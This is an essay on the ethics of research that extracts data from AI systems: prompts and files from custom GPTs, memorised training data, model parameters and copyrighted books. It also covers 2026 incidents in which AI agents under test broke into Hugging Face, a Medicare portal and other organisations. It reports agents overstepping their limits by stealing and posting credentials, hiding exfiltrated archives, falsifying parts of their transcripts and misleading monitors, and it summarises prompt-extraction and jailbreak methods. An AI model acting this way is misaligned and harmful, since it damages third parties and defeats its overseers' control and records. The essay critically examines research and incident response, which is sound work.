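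The copyright finding required a person or a program to look inside the files, but it needed fewer files than the team read. With a rate near 0.29, about 80 PDFs would give a margin of error of ten percentage points, and about 315 would give a margin of five. These figures assume the files are independent, which they probably aren't, because a builder who uploads one textbook is likely to upload several. Sampling one file from each GPT would avoid that problem, though the researchers would then have to adjust for some GPTs having more files than others. They could also have used a program to search for copyright notices and checked only the doubtful cases themselves.

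A file name may be enough to identify a published book. The paper prints an example of the traffic that includes a file named with the title and year of a programming textbook. A list of such names would have let publishers check for their own titles without anyone downloading a copy. File names reveal less about internal documents.

It is also unclear what the 28.8% measures. The researchers call it an approximate lower bound on infringement, but a notice that forbids copying doesn't show that the builder lacked permission. A training company might upload its own manual, notice included, so the figure could be too high. It could also be too low, because the researchers counted research papers and lecture slides as potentially legitimate, though the copyright owners may not have agreed to the upload. The figure is good evidence that many GPTs contained commercial books, but weaker evidence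 of how many builders broke the law.

Reading the files can also reveal harm that a count would miss. Yan and colleagues found internal bank audit records among their files, which a bank would surely want to know about. Researchers can justify opening a sample of files to look for such harm if they plan to warn the owners of whatever they find. The paper mentions no such warning.

### What the teams promised

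The five studies differ considerably in the material collected and the promises made. The table's figure of 96 GPTs tested by Wu and colleagues is calculated from the percentages they report.

| Study | What the team took | What it reports doing | What it doesn't mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | System prompts from 210 of 216 GPTs; files from all 24 GPTs where they tried | Told OpenAI before publishing; deleted all extracted prompts and files; removed identifying details from examples | Telling builders |
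| Liang and colleagues | 961 public or already leaked prompts; an unstated number of prompts and documents from realistic attack simulations | Deleted the material from the simulations after the experiments and will not release it; shared the research with platforms | How much the simulations obtained |
| Shen and colleagues | Access to 1,177 files, of which two authors read 566 PDFs | Got ethics approval; restricted access; discarded personal information before storage; told OpenAI | A deletion date; telling builders |
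| Yan and colleagues | 3,645 complete files from 618 GPTs | Collected no personal user data; kept to OpenAI's message limit | Telling OpenAI or builders; deletion |
| Wu and colleagues | Prompts from 77 of 96 top-ranked GPTs with a basic attack, and from at least 16 of the other 19 with further methods; details of 40 custom tools and 24 knowledge files | Kept and spread no "disallowed content"; used sensitive outputs only for evaluation; cleaned or shortened published outputs | Telling OpenAI or builders; deleting the prompts and files |

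A team may have done something it didn't write down, so the last column isn't a list of failures. But readers can rely only on what a team wrote, and two of the promises are weaker than they look.

In Wu and colleagues' statement, "disallowed content" most naturally means material that breaks OpenAI's usage rules. The team had some of this material because they had also tested whether GPTs would produce violent pictures and summarise erotic stories. On that reading, the promise doesn't cover the builders' prompts and files, which the team needed to keep for a while to rebuild the GPTs. The paper also names some of the GPTs whose files it describes, and its supporting material identifies all those tested.

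Yan and colleagues say their research involved no personal user data. That may be literally true if "user" means someone who chats with a GPT. But audit records of a bank's transactions may well name its customers, who are third parties like the agency's candidates. The statement doesn't explain how the team could exclude personal data from 3,645 files.

According to the same statement, the team strictly followed OpenAI's limit of 40 messages in three hours. The limit applied per account, and the team rotated among nine. OpenAI also uses CAPTCHA tests and other measures to block automated visitors, and the team chose software that could avoid most of its detection. An ethics statement should discuss this, because readers who see only the sentence about the limit would assume that OpenAI's rules posed no difficulty.

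The deletion promise from Yu and colleagues is the clearest of the five because it covers everything they extracted, although outsiders can't verify it. Their disclosure also had some effect, since by the time they wrote the paper OpenAI had tried to stop outsiders from requesting file details directly. The following year, Shen and colleagues still found file counts and types in the store's metadata, and file names in the traffic.

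The problem kept returning, so each new study could claim to be useful, but repeating the same extraction adds less once several teams have reported high rates. Shen and colleagues added something new by tracing the download flaw to one tool and checking replies against a reliable list. Wu and colleagues usefully covered newer models, but they could have checked whether the old attacks still worked on a few GPTs of their own before trying them on the most popular ones in the store.

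### Builders who had said no

Some builders tell their chatbot not to reveal its instructions or files. Shen and colleagues found 12 GPTs with the code tool that did not reveal their files. Six had been instructed not to, and the other six were misconfigured. The team then used another of the leaks to read the material, found the six instructions and printed three of them. One mentions Magento, a program for running online shops, which narrows down whose chatbot it was. Yan and colleagues quoted part of another builder's rules next to the GPT's identification number, so any reader could find the chatbot.

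Wu and colleagues called the 19 GPTs that had withstood the basic attack "Protected GPTs" and tried 12 more methods on them. The most successful method worked on 16.

The case against continuing after a refusal starts with consent. Builders rarely get a chance to tell a researcher what they would allow, and a written refusal is the closest most of them come. A researcher who tries 12 more methods after a refusal can't plausibly claim not to have known that the builder objected. A refusal could also strengthen the legal argument that a hidden prompt is off limits. The extra attempts also test the most careful builders the most, which is hard to reconcile with the Menlo Report's principle of Justice.

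Some builders instruct their chatbots not to reveal their prompts or files. Researchers can argue for testing these chatbots anyway, because the instruction is addressed to the chatbot and a thief will ignore it. A builder who trusts the instruction may upload files they would otherwise have left out. The people named in those files never agreed to rely on one sentence for their privacy, and they would probably prefer that a researcher found the weakness first. Excluding every chatbot with such an instruction would also distort the measured leak rate and prevent researchers from testing whether the common advice to add one works. Yu and colleagues found that several prompts and files containing such instructions had leaked anyway.

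These arguments are a good reason to test refusals, but a much weaker reason to test them on the people who wrote them. Shen and colleagues put the three refusals into 12 GPTs of their own, nine with an added system prompt and three without, and gave each GPT four invented files. One refusal had protected its original GPT but protected no files when combined with any of three other system prompts. Another worked with one of those prompts and failed with two. The third, which explicitly forbade downloads, let out only one file in all its tests. The researchers learned that refusals are unreliable and that explicit wording helps, which they could also have learned from refusals they had written themselves.

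Two other teams also tested refusal instructions without attacking the chatbot of a builder who had added one. In Yu and colleagues' study, four of the researchers attacked GPTs that the team had set up with a popular defensive instruction and modelled on OpenAI's own image-making GPT. Each had up to ten attempts at each of four GPTs, and they succeeded in 13 of the 16 cases. All three failures came when they were trying to extract the system prompt and the code tool was off. Liang and colleagues added a one-line refusal instruction to prompts they had supplied to Llama 2, an openly available model from Meta. The share of prompts that leaked in full fell only from 37% to 29%, a difference well within the variation between their attacks.

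Tests like these can't show how often real builders' refusals hold. A researcher can measure that by making one attempt on each chatbot, recording any refusal as a result, and stopping there. Wu and colleagues had this finding, 19 of 96, before they tried the other 12 methods. Those methods showed that determined attackers can get through, but the team could have tested them on copies with invented instructions.

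Sometimes a researcher learns that a builder refused disclosure only by reading the text the refusal should have protected, as Yu and colleagues did. The researcher can't undo that, but can stop there, delete the text without publishing it, and tell the builder that the instruction failed. The builder is relying on that instruction and may have uploaded a staff list or a customer file because of it. Demir and colleagues' warnings about exposed keys showed that contacting many builders is practical, and OpenAI could forward messages to builders whose addresses the researcher doesn't have.

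## Extracting memorised training data and model parameters

Memorised training data can't be deleted like a file leaking from a custom GPT, or closed off like DeepSeek's database, because the text is stored in the model's parameters. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), a legal paper, cites estimates that language models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences, but cautions that these are averages from particular methods, models and datasets. It also argues that memorised text is in a model whether or not anyone extracts it. A researcher who extracts a stranger's phone number from a chatbot therefore hasn't created the exposure, but has added a copy that is easier to find and read.

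Unlike the candidates in the recruitment agency's spreadsheet, the people whose details a model has memorised can't be listed. A researcher learns who they are only when their details appear, so can't ask for their consent beforehand.

Deletion also achieves less, since the model can still give the same phone number to somebody else. The researcher should still delete the reply, because a collection of extracted details can be more dangerous than the model. A model may produce a real number among pages of nonsense, whereas the research file may hold hundreds of numbers already checked and sorted.

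### Personal details from GPT-2 and ChatGPT

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, tested GPT-2, a publicly released model that OpenAI had trained on web pages. They generated 600,000 passages with the model, used statistical signs of memorisation to select 1,800, and found that 604 contained text copied from the training set. Of these, 46 included people's names outside news stories, and 16 included private individuals' contact details. One passage contained a person's full name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number.

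The team chose GPT-2 partly because the model and its source pages were public, so anything they extracted was public too. They acknowledged that this didn't remove the ethical problem. The person with the fax number had posted those details as a contact for a software project, and the model reproduced them with no connection to the project. This breaches what privacy scholars call contextual integrity, the principle that information should stay within the setting for which someone shared it. GPT-2 had also memorised text that had since disappeared from the web, and was now the main remaining source for it.

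The team masked personal details in the paper and reported their findings to OpenAI. They contacted the person whose partly masked details appear in the paper's example and got permission to use it. Their ethics section doesn't mention contacting anyone else or deleting the samples. They recognised that masking gave incomplete protection, because anyone could repeat the attack and recover the details.

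Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, extracted training data from a commercial product, ChatGPT. OpenAI had trained it to behave as a helpful assistant, and it hardly ever repeated training data in response to ordinary requests, but an odd prompt made it do so. With $200 of queries, the team obtained more than 10,000 distinct memorised passages, the longest over 4,000 characters, and the personal details of dozens of people.

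They then examined 15,000 replies and reported that 16.9% of those they tested contained personal information the model had memorised. That figure doesn't show how many private people the model exposed, because the search also counted web addresses and social media names, and several replies can concern the same person.

The team found the flaw on 11 July 2023, told OpenAI on 30 August and waited 90 days before publishing. Under the working rules, researchers should report a flaw as soon as is practical after confirming it, and 50 days is a long time to wait. But the researchers didn't realise at first that the strange output was training data, so they may have confirmed the flaw well after July. Other people noticed the same behaviour in early August without recognising what it was, which made further delay riskier. The team also told the developers of the other models they had studied.

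The researchers don't mention, in the main text of their paper, contacting the people whose details appeared or deleting the material. Schneier (2023), in *Extracting GPT's Training Data*, quotes the team's summary, which described the model giving out the email address and phone number of "some unsuspecting entity". According to 404 Media, the details came from the email signature of a real founder and chief executive and included a mobile number.

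The team had good reason to use an aggressive method, because a researcher who used only ordinary requests would have concluded that ChatGPT had memorised almost nothing. The team took the 1,000 longest passages that ChatGPT had revealed, gave it most of each one, and asked it to continue. It supplied the next 50 tokens, the word pieces that models read and write, only 3.5% of the time. A related OpenAI model without the conversational training did so 75% of the time.

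EPIC found that four newer chatbots, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Meta AI, refused, at least initially, to give out a home address. A refusal doesn't show that the address is missing from the model, and an answer wouldn't prove memorisation, since a chatbot may be able to look up an address online. Testers can learn how a chatbot handles such requests by asking for their own address.

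### Checking the text against the web

Because a model can invent a plausible phone number, researchers have to check whether the text it produces came from its training data. They can ask the developer to check, but companies usually keep their training sets secret, so researchers compare the output with copies of the web instead.

For GPT-2, the researchers searched Google by hand for each of the 1,800 selected passages, then sent them all to OpenAI, which compared them with the original training data. Nasr and colleagues automated the check by combining four public datasets into nine terabytes of text and counting a passage as memorised if at least 50 tokens in a row matched. To choose that threshold, they measured how much newly published news articles overlapped with older text by chance. Apart from direct quotations, they found no overlap longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that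 figure.

A match can still mislead if the prompt supplied the answer. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) re-examines a test in which a model reproduced a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. The same procedure made Llama 2 13B reproduce a remark of similar length that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, after the model's training had ended. The model couldn't have memorised that remark, so its success with the Gretzky line doesn't prove memorisation. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) therefore recommends negative controls, which are tests on text from outside the training data that should show no extraction. A team that asks a chatbot for real people's phone numbers could also ask for those of invented people, to see how often it makes up a number.

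Whether checking exposes people further depends on the method. If a program compares replies with a dataset on the team's own computer, outsiders learn nothing and nobody has to read the matches. The team must hold a very large copy of the web, which contains many other people's details, but Nasr and colleagues used datasets that others could already obtain.

Searching by hand is more intrusive than the automatic check. To find out what that check had missed, the team split 494 replies into pieces and searched for each on Google. They found that 150 of the replies were memorised, while the check against their own dataset had found only 70. Each search sends the text to Google, which probably has it already if the page is still online. If the owner has taken the page down, the search creates a new record of text the owner tried to remove. When a reply contains personal details, the searcher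 also sees the rest of the page and so learns more about the person than the model revealed. The team could have limited the hand searches to passages with no personal information, such as software licences. Their estimate of how many memorised personal details the automatic check missed would then have been less certain, since the dataset may cover such details better or worse than it covers licences.

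Confirming extracted data can cause harm even when it adds no new text. A name and phone number in a model's reply might be invented, but once the researcher confirms them, they are a verified record. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) gives the example of a model trained on hospital data, where learning that someone's record was in the training set reveals that the person was a patient. Researchers shouldn't publish whether a named person's record was used to train such a model.

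The developer can check extracted text against the training set with the least exposure, because it already holds that set. OpenAI did this for GPT-2 and also counted how often certain strings appeared. But a company has an interest in reporting few matches. Researchers can guard against this by including passages that are almost certainly in the training data, such as well-known Wikipedia articles, and seeing whether the company reports them.

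Researchers who want to understand how memorisation happens may not need a commercial product. For *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025), researchers confirmed that GPT-2 and two other models hadn't memorised the addresses in a known set of emails, gave the models extra training on those emails, then used a program to search the output for the addresses. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) also used extra training, because the researchers couldn't get the original training data. These designs show what makes a model memorise text, but they can't show whose phone numbers ChatGPT has memorised.

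### One layer of OpenAI's models

Model parameters raise a simpler question, because the company that trained the model owns them. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that ordinary customers could recover part of a commercial model through its API, the interface that lets other software send it requests. One of the paper's fourteen authors worked at OpenAI, but nine worked at its competitor Google DeepMind, so without permission the research would have looked a lot like industrial espionage.

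A language model's last step turns an internal list of *h* numbers into *l* scores, one for every token in its vocabulary. It does this by multiplying the list by a table of parameters, *W*, with *l* rows and *h* columns. If a researcher collects the scores for many prompts as the columns of a matrix *Q*, and the corresponding internal lists are the columns of *H*, then:

Q = W × H, so rank(Q) ≤ h

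The rank is the size of the largest set of columns in which none is a combination of the others. It stops growing at *h* however many prompts the researcher sends, so they can find the model's internal width without recovering *W*. Recovering *W* takes a further step, and the result still differs from the real table by an unknown transformation.

The researchers could therefore choose how much to take. They first tested the method on openly available models, and in five of six cases they got the width right to within one. They then tested it on five OpenAI models, the only production models for which they could get permission in advance. From two older ones, ada and babbage, they took the entire last layer for under $20. They also recovered the width of the other three, but according to their results table they did not run the full attack on those, "to preserve security of the weights". They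 estimated that it would have cost up to $8,000.

OpenAI confirmed the widths were correct. The researchers then deleted all data associated with the attack. At OpenAI's request, they withheld the widths of the two gpt-3.5-turbo models, but they published the others because OpenAI had since retired those models. They notified every service they knew to be vulnerable and sent advance copies of the paper to others that might be vulnerable. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to make the attack harder or more expensive.

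Outsiders can't verify the deletion, but that matters little in this case because the researchers had taken secrets only from OpenAI, which knew what they had and on what terms. Deleting the copy also put things back almost as they were, since only OpenAI still had the parameters and the researchers were left knowing a few numbers.

Working with the companies' permission did limit the research, because readers can't check the withheld numbers and the results cover only companies willing to take part. The tests on open models make up for much of this, since anyone can repeat them.

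### Whole books from commercial models

Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025) showed in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* that extraction still worked on newer products. They used two new attacks to recover thousands of training examples from popular commercial models. Much of the work since then has concerned copyrighted books.

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, gave four commercial models the opening of a book and asked them to continue it. They then measured how much of the book the output reproduced in long, nearly exact passages. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, this was 95.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% for Grok 3 and 4.0% for GPT-4.1. Claude and GPT-4.1 needed a jailbreak first. These figures come from single runs with different settings, so the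 researchers don't use them to rank the models. They tried eleven books still in copyright, and most attempts recovered 10% or less.

The team found in August 2025 that the method worked, told all four companies on 9 September, and waited 90 days before publishing. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the report. By 29 November, Anthropic had stopped offering Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its chat interface, but the method still worked on some of the systems when the 90 days ended. Publishing anyway is defensible for novels, since readers can easily find a copy of *Harry Potter* without attacking a chatbot, but it would be harder to defend if the output had been home addresses.

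The team sensibly released full comparisons only for *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, which are both in the public domain, so readers can judge how close the copies are without receiving a copyrighted book. The team didn't explain in its disclosure statement what happened to the generated copies of the other books. It had to use copyrighted books to test whether a company's safeguards protect works that are still in copyright.

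Extra training can also bring out memorised text. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that extra training led GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek models to reproduce copyrighted books word for word. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026), a commentary on that work, points out that earlier researchers had extracted passages of *New York Times* articles from ChatGPT in this way, and suggests that much more may remain undiscovered. It also stresses that such a test should count only text the model memorised before the extra training, not text the researchers had just put in.

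This research affects authors differently from people whose phone numbers appear in the extracted text. An author's name is on the book, so a researcher knows in advance whose work is involved and can ask the publisher. The text is already on sale, so a private copy in a research file does little harm, though publishing it could reduce sales. Authors may even want researchers to succeed. Ahmed and colleagues note that the judges in the two US copyright cases decided by then said the authors had brought no compelling evidence that the models could reproduce their books. A German court had found that both the output and the memorised text in the model could infringe copyright, but that ruling was under appeal at the time.

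Someone whose address is in a model gains much less from being in the sample. They benefit if the company fixes the problem, but they would benefit just as much if the researcher had extracted someone else's address.

### Masking, contact and counts

Masking can fail even to keep details from a paper's readers. If a paper blacks out half an email signature, a reader can search for the other half to find the rest. Replacing the whole signature with a description, such as "a company founder's email address and mobile number", gives the reader the same evidence.

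Masking also protects people from false claims. GPT-2 generated a news article about the real murder of a woman in 2013 that attributed the murder to a victim of the 2016 Orlando nightclub shooting. A passage like this can make a false claim even if every name in it is real, so finding each fragment on the web doesn't make the passage safe to print.

Contacting people seems more respectful, but it can alarm them. In November 2023 the *New York Times* reporter Jeremy White received an email from Rui Zhu, a doctoral candidate at Indiana University Bloomington, who explained that he had got the address from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. White called the message alarming in his account, which the Oman Observer republished as *How strangers got my email from ChatGPT* (2024). According to IAPP's *Researchers claim they found personal information using AI*, Zhu claimed to have obtained the addresses of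 more than 30 of the newspaper's employees. IBTimes UK's *New Study Links OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo To Alarming Privacy Threats* reports that he contacted several people.

A reporter's email address isn't very sensitive, and White was able to warn the public. But the email used the leaked address, and a reply would have confirmed that it worked. A private person might be frightened to get a letter at a home address that a chatbot had given to a stranger, and could do little about it because they couldn't remove the address from the model. To contact everyone affected, a researcher would also have to keep the details longer and work out who each person was.

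Contacting a person whose details a model has reproduced is most useful when they can act on the information, for instance by changing a leaked password, or when the researcher wants to publish those details, as in the GPT-2 study. The researcher should use a public route if there is one, such as the software project's own page, instead of a home address or private number from the model's reply. In other cases, it is usually better for the researcher to send the developer the exact strings privately, ask it to block them, and then delete their own copy. Blocking makes the text harder to extract but leaves it in the model.

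Counts alone are enough to answer most questions about scale. A program can flag possible personal details, match them, count them by type and discard the text. Readers then can't check individual cases, so the team should publish the program and its results on data about invented people, to show how often it produces false positives.

*LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries* (2026), a study from another field, had 15 people run AI tools over their own Amazon and YouTube records on their own computers and send the researchers only scores and summary statistics. Extraction researchers could adapt this by asking volunteers to test whether a chatbot reveals their own phone numbers and to report yes or no. The study's participants all had ties to the research team, and volunteers for an extraction study would probably also be unusual, for example in having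 more about themselves online. Their results would therefore be a poor estimate of how often chatbots reveal the public's phone numbers, but everyone whose number was tested would have agreed to it.

### What a company's consent can settle

OpenAI's approval settled almost every ethical question in the parameter study, because OpenAI owned what the researchers took and could set conditions on its use. Its approval couldn't settle those questions for memorised personal details. The agency's candidates at least gave their details to the agency, but most people whose web pages end up in a training set never gave OpenAI their details or any permission that it could pass on to researchers.

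The company's consent still removes most of the risk that it will sue or close the researcher's account, and lets the researcher check output against the real training data. Consent may also matter under the GDPR. *Beyond Disclosure* treats extraction as a disclosure of personal data that needs a legal basis, and notes that the same output can have different legal consequences for a researcher, an attacker and an ordinary user. A researcher working for the company can rely on its legal basis, if it has one, but an independent researcher can't, nor can they claim to have found the data by accident when the study set out to extract it.

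Requiring the company's approval first is a fair rule for research that extracts parameters, since a refusal mainly protects the company's own property. For research that extracts personal details, the same rule would let the company block findings that could damage it, and the people at risk would never learn that someone had wanted to check. Without Nasr and colleagues' unusual prompt, OpenAI's customers would have had little reason to doubt that ChatGPT's training kept such details private.

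A company's approval or refusal therefore doesn't determine whether a study of personal details is ethical, although refusal may make the study unlawful or a breach of the terms of service. Either way, the researcher has to justify the number of strangers' details the study will reveal, which is much easier if a program reads the model's replies and keeps only a tally.

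## When AI agents under test take data no one asked for

A laboratory that tests AI agents can end up with other people's data without anyone there deciding to take it, unlike researchers who deliberately extract memorised phone numbers from a chatbot. An agent works through a task over many steps, running programs and opening files. In 2026, agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations' systems and took passwords, source code and database rows.

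The main record of such a test is the transcript, which contains the model's written reasoning, the commands it ran and the output it received. If an agent opens a firm's customer table, the rows go into the transcript, so deleting the agent's working files doesn't remove them. Laboratories keep huge numbers of transcripts to study how their models behave, and a customer's details can remain in one for months before any employee sees them.

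### Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running exercises to measure how well two of its models could hack. The agents were supposed to have no internet access, but they got it, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI described the intrusion in a technical report the following month.

The agents downloaded four private code repositories. They read credentials for Hugging Face's production databases, cloud accounts, private network and staff messaging system, along with dozens of keys to other companies' services. They also copied rows from private datasets and took a private 731-megabyte file from one user's account. The file belonged to CyberGym, a collection of hacking exercises for AI models.

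The day before the break-in, an agent had found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset. It confirmed that the credentials allowed changes to the site, then posted them on a message board where other agents could use them. Demir and colleagues also tried leaked keys, but they warned the keys' owners.

The agents made the exposure worse by passing material to one another through public pages. One copied a few rows from a private dataset into a public one. Another encrypted a private 16-megabyte archive, split it into five parts and uploaded them to a public dataset. Agents also used a leaked login to enter a stranger's account on another storage service and stored credentials there. OpenAI doesn't say whether any outsider downloaded this material while it was public.

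Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents were mainly trying to find out how their exercises were scored. That may explain why several of the private files the agents took were test material, not personal details. The credentials could have given access to systems that held both kinds of data.

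OpenAI's responders preserved the files in the stranger's storage account before removing the public copies. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the preserved files and contacted Hugging Face, which had announced an intrusion four days earlier. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, which helped show that both companies were investigating the same incident. If OpenAI's staff had deleted the files on sight, as its 2025 rules required of outside researchers, they would have destroyed this evidence.

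OpenAI's report doesn't mention deleting or returning the repositories, the dataset rows or the user's file, though OpenAI may have settled this privately with Hugging Face. The report does say that OpenAI moved the research model's saved versions to restricted storage and removed the other copies. OpenAI could also have reported what it did with the stolen data without revealing anything sensitive.

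Several groups saw at least some of the material afterwards. About 1,200 agents had used the message board. OpenAI's outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, worked on the investigation. OpenAI also gave more than a thousand unredacted transcripts to Wijk and Cotra of METR, an AI evaluation organisation, and to Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research. The three worked at OpenAI for a total of six days.

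Giving the reviewers unredacted transcripts was reasonable, because OpenAI would otherwise have controlled what they could see. But they were studying how the agents reasoned and cooperated, which rarely required the text of a password or a row of data. Someone independent of OpenAI could have replaced each secret with a consistent label, so that the reviewers could still follow it from one agent to another. This would have taken time, and the reviewers were working while OpenAI's investigation was still under way.

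### The Medicare statistics portal

An earlier OpenAI incident took much longer to come to light. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the Australian government tabled in parliament on 23 November after a senator asked for them.

On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from Australia's national health statistics institute. It then broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the country's public health insurance. According to OpenAI, the agent read parts of the portal's program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file and read it back. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or credentials.

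OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after a review of billions of past test and training runs. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September, offering a briefing and supporting evidence, so it evidently still had a record of what the agent had done.

The email described a "security vulnerability" and went to an address for tip-offs from the public, where an outside researcher would also have reported a flaw. But OpenAI's own software had used this flaw to get in. The agency's staff opened the email almost 36 hours later, in a daily check of the inbox, and did not confirm the flaw until 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learned of the incident nine days after the email. Services Australia is responsible for part of that delay, but OpenAI could have shortened it by also phoning the coordinator's office.

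### Three organisations, then a fourth incident

OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. The company reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its Claude models had broken into three real organisations. The exercises involved invented companies, and the prompts wrongly told the models that they had no internet access.

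The model Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. It extracted credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, including a security firm's malware scanner. It then used credentials from that firm to get further into the firm's systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and got into one company's web application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

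In a longer assessment in September, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.7 had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records, neither of which Anthropic had mentioned in July. The company needed both facts to decide what to restore and which of its users to warn. Anthropic also disclosed a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6.

### Limits set before the test

In theory, data minimisation is easy to apply here. The laboratories were testing how well their models could hack, using exercises made for that purpose, so they needed no data from Hugging Face or from a real company. Reading ten rows instead of a thousand is better for the people concerned, but it still exceeds what the test required.

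A laboratory has to count what all its agents take together, because a limit on each agent would not be enough. One agent read ten protected rows from a dataset on Hugging Face, which would be modest for a single human tester. But roughly 700 agents joined the attack, and some repeated methods that others had already shown to work.

A lab can also tell its agents which systems they may touch, which none of Anthropic's prompts did. When Anthropic later replayed parts of the Opus 4.7 transcript with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Instructions are less dependable with other models. When Anthropic edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model's behaviour barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous.

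OpenAI reported a larger effect. In an evaluation it built after the incident, its agents' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software of its commercial products. Laboratories remove safeguards in these tests to measure the most a model can do. But a laboratory could probably remove a filter that blocks hacking and still keep an instruction to stay inside the exercise.

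The choice of tasks matters too. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's evaluation. These made up 22% of all the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board, so agents seem to have been most likely to look elsewhere when they had no way to finish a task. Dropping all 198 would remove much of the temptation, but some may be very hard rather than impossible, and hard tasks are useful for measuring the best models.

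Testers sometimes deliberately give a model internet access. The UK government's AI Security Institute did so with Mythos 5, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Such a test needs a written list of permitted systems, and software to enforce it, because the model can also reach systems that belong to other people.

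### Stopping the run and telling the owner

The stop rule assumes that whoever comes across sensitive data can decide to stop. When a lab tests an AI agent, the agent comes across the data, and the employees who could end the test may be asleep. Anthropic's models did not reliably stop on their own. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the system was real, and carried on. The research model stopped, but when Anthropic reran it from points in the same transcript, it usually continued the attack.

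The employees therefore have to find out quickly. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual network activity, which staff traced to the hacking evaluation. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. They may have had no sign that outsiders were at risk, but a pause would have delayed testing by a few days at most.

OpenAI has since reversed the presumption. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. This would have been a great improvement in June, but it is still slow compared with the agents. On 11 July, a Hugging Face server first disclosed its private settings at 04:38 UTC, and its credentials were on the agents' message board 26 minutes later, at 05:04.

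A stop rule for agents should therefore work automatically, for example by suspending a run as soon as it contacts an unlisted system. Anthropic found that its new monitors, which block actions while a model is working, reliably caught the behaviour in its incidents. Monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed Mythos 5's behaviour, because its claims to be in a simulation misled them too. Anthropic was testing its own tools, but the results suggest that a monitor should judge an agent by its actions and give little weight to its explanations.

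Prompt notice is easier to measure.

| Incident | From the first access until the laboratory recognised it | From then until it contacted the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 9 days | Same day |
| Medicare portal | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days |
| Anthropic's three organisations | About three months for the earliest | 3 days, with one organisation still out of reach when Anthropic published |

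The 29-day delay is the hardest part to defend, because a first notice doesn't need to be complete. OpenAI may have wanted to check what the agent had done before alarming a government. Anthropic took only a weekend, and although its first account lacked important facts, it could add them later.

The delay before the laboratory finds out, shown in the middle column, matters more for the owners, and a notification deadline that runs from discovery does not shorten it. Such a deadline even gives laboratories a slight incentive not to look. A better rule would also set a deadline for reviewing each test that could have reached the internet, so that a laboratory can't put off its duty to notify by leaving the transcripts unread.

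### Searching old transcripts

Anthropic's July review missed the January incident. It covered only the transcripts in which the company believed Claude could have had internet access, and it left out a set that also had access. Staff noticed the omitted transcripts in August while collecting transcripts for METR, which led them to the incident.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them, or 1.9%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. The method also protected privacy fairly well, since people probably read only a tiny share of the flagged transcripts.

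A scan of this kind works only if the data is recognisable. OpenAI's agents wrote messages into folder names, encrypted an archive and recovered credentials from a picture, and a search for web addresses or key patterns could miss all three. Some transcripts are also wrong. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, always on a small scale, by making one command look like another. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. The two findings may concern different records, but a victim would want to know which ones the laboratory relied on.

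Network logs can be used to check an agent's transcript, because they show which computers the agent contacted even if the transcript is wrong. They also usually contain less personal data, since they can record the destination and volume of traffic without its contents. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, asked Anthropic in a September letter whether anyone had collected network logs from the test environments and who was responsible for reviewing them.

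### Deleting the data or keeping the evidence

Under the working rules, a researcher deletes confidential data once the disclosure is over. But a laboratory that deleted everything as soon as it discovered an incident could harm the victim. The first two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact hadn't noticed the break-ins, so Anthropic's transcripts may be the best account of what happened to them. If Opus 4.7 downloaded some of the records it deleted, and the affected company had no backup, Anthropic might hold the only copy.

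Routine deletion carries a similar risk. If OpenAI had deleted every transcript after 30 days, the Medicare run would probably have been gone before the review reached it, and Australian officials would have had only their own logs. The record of Anthropic's January incident would also have been deleted long before August.

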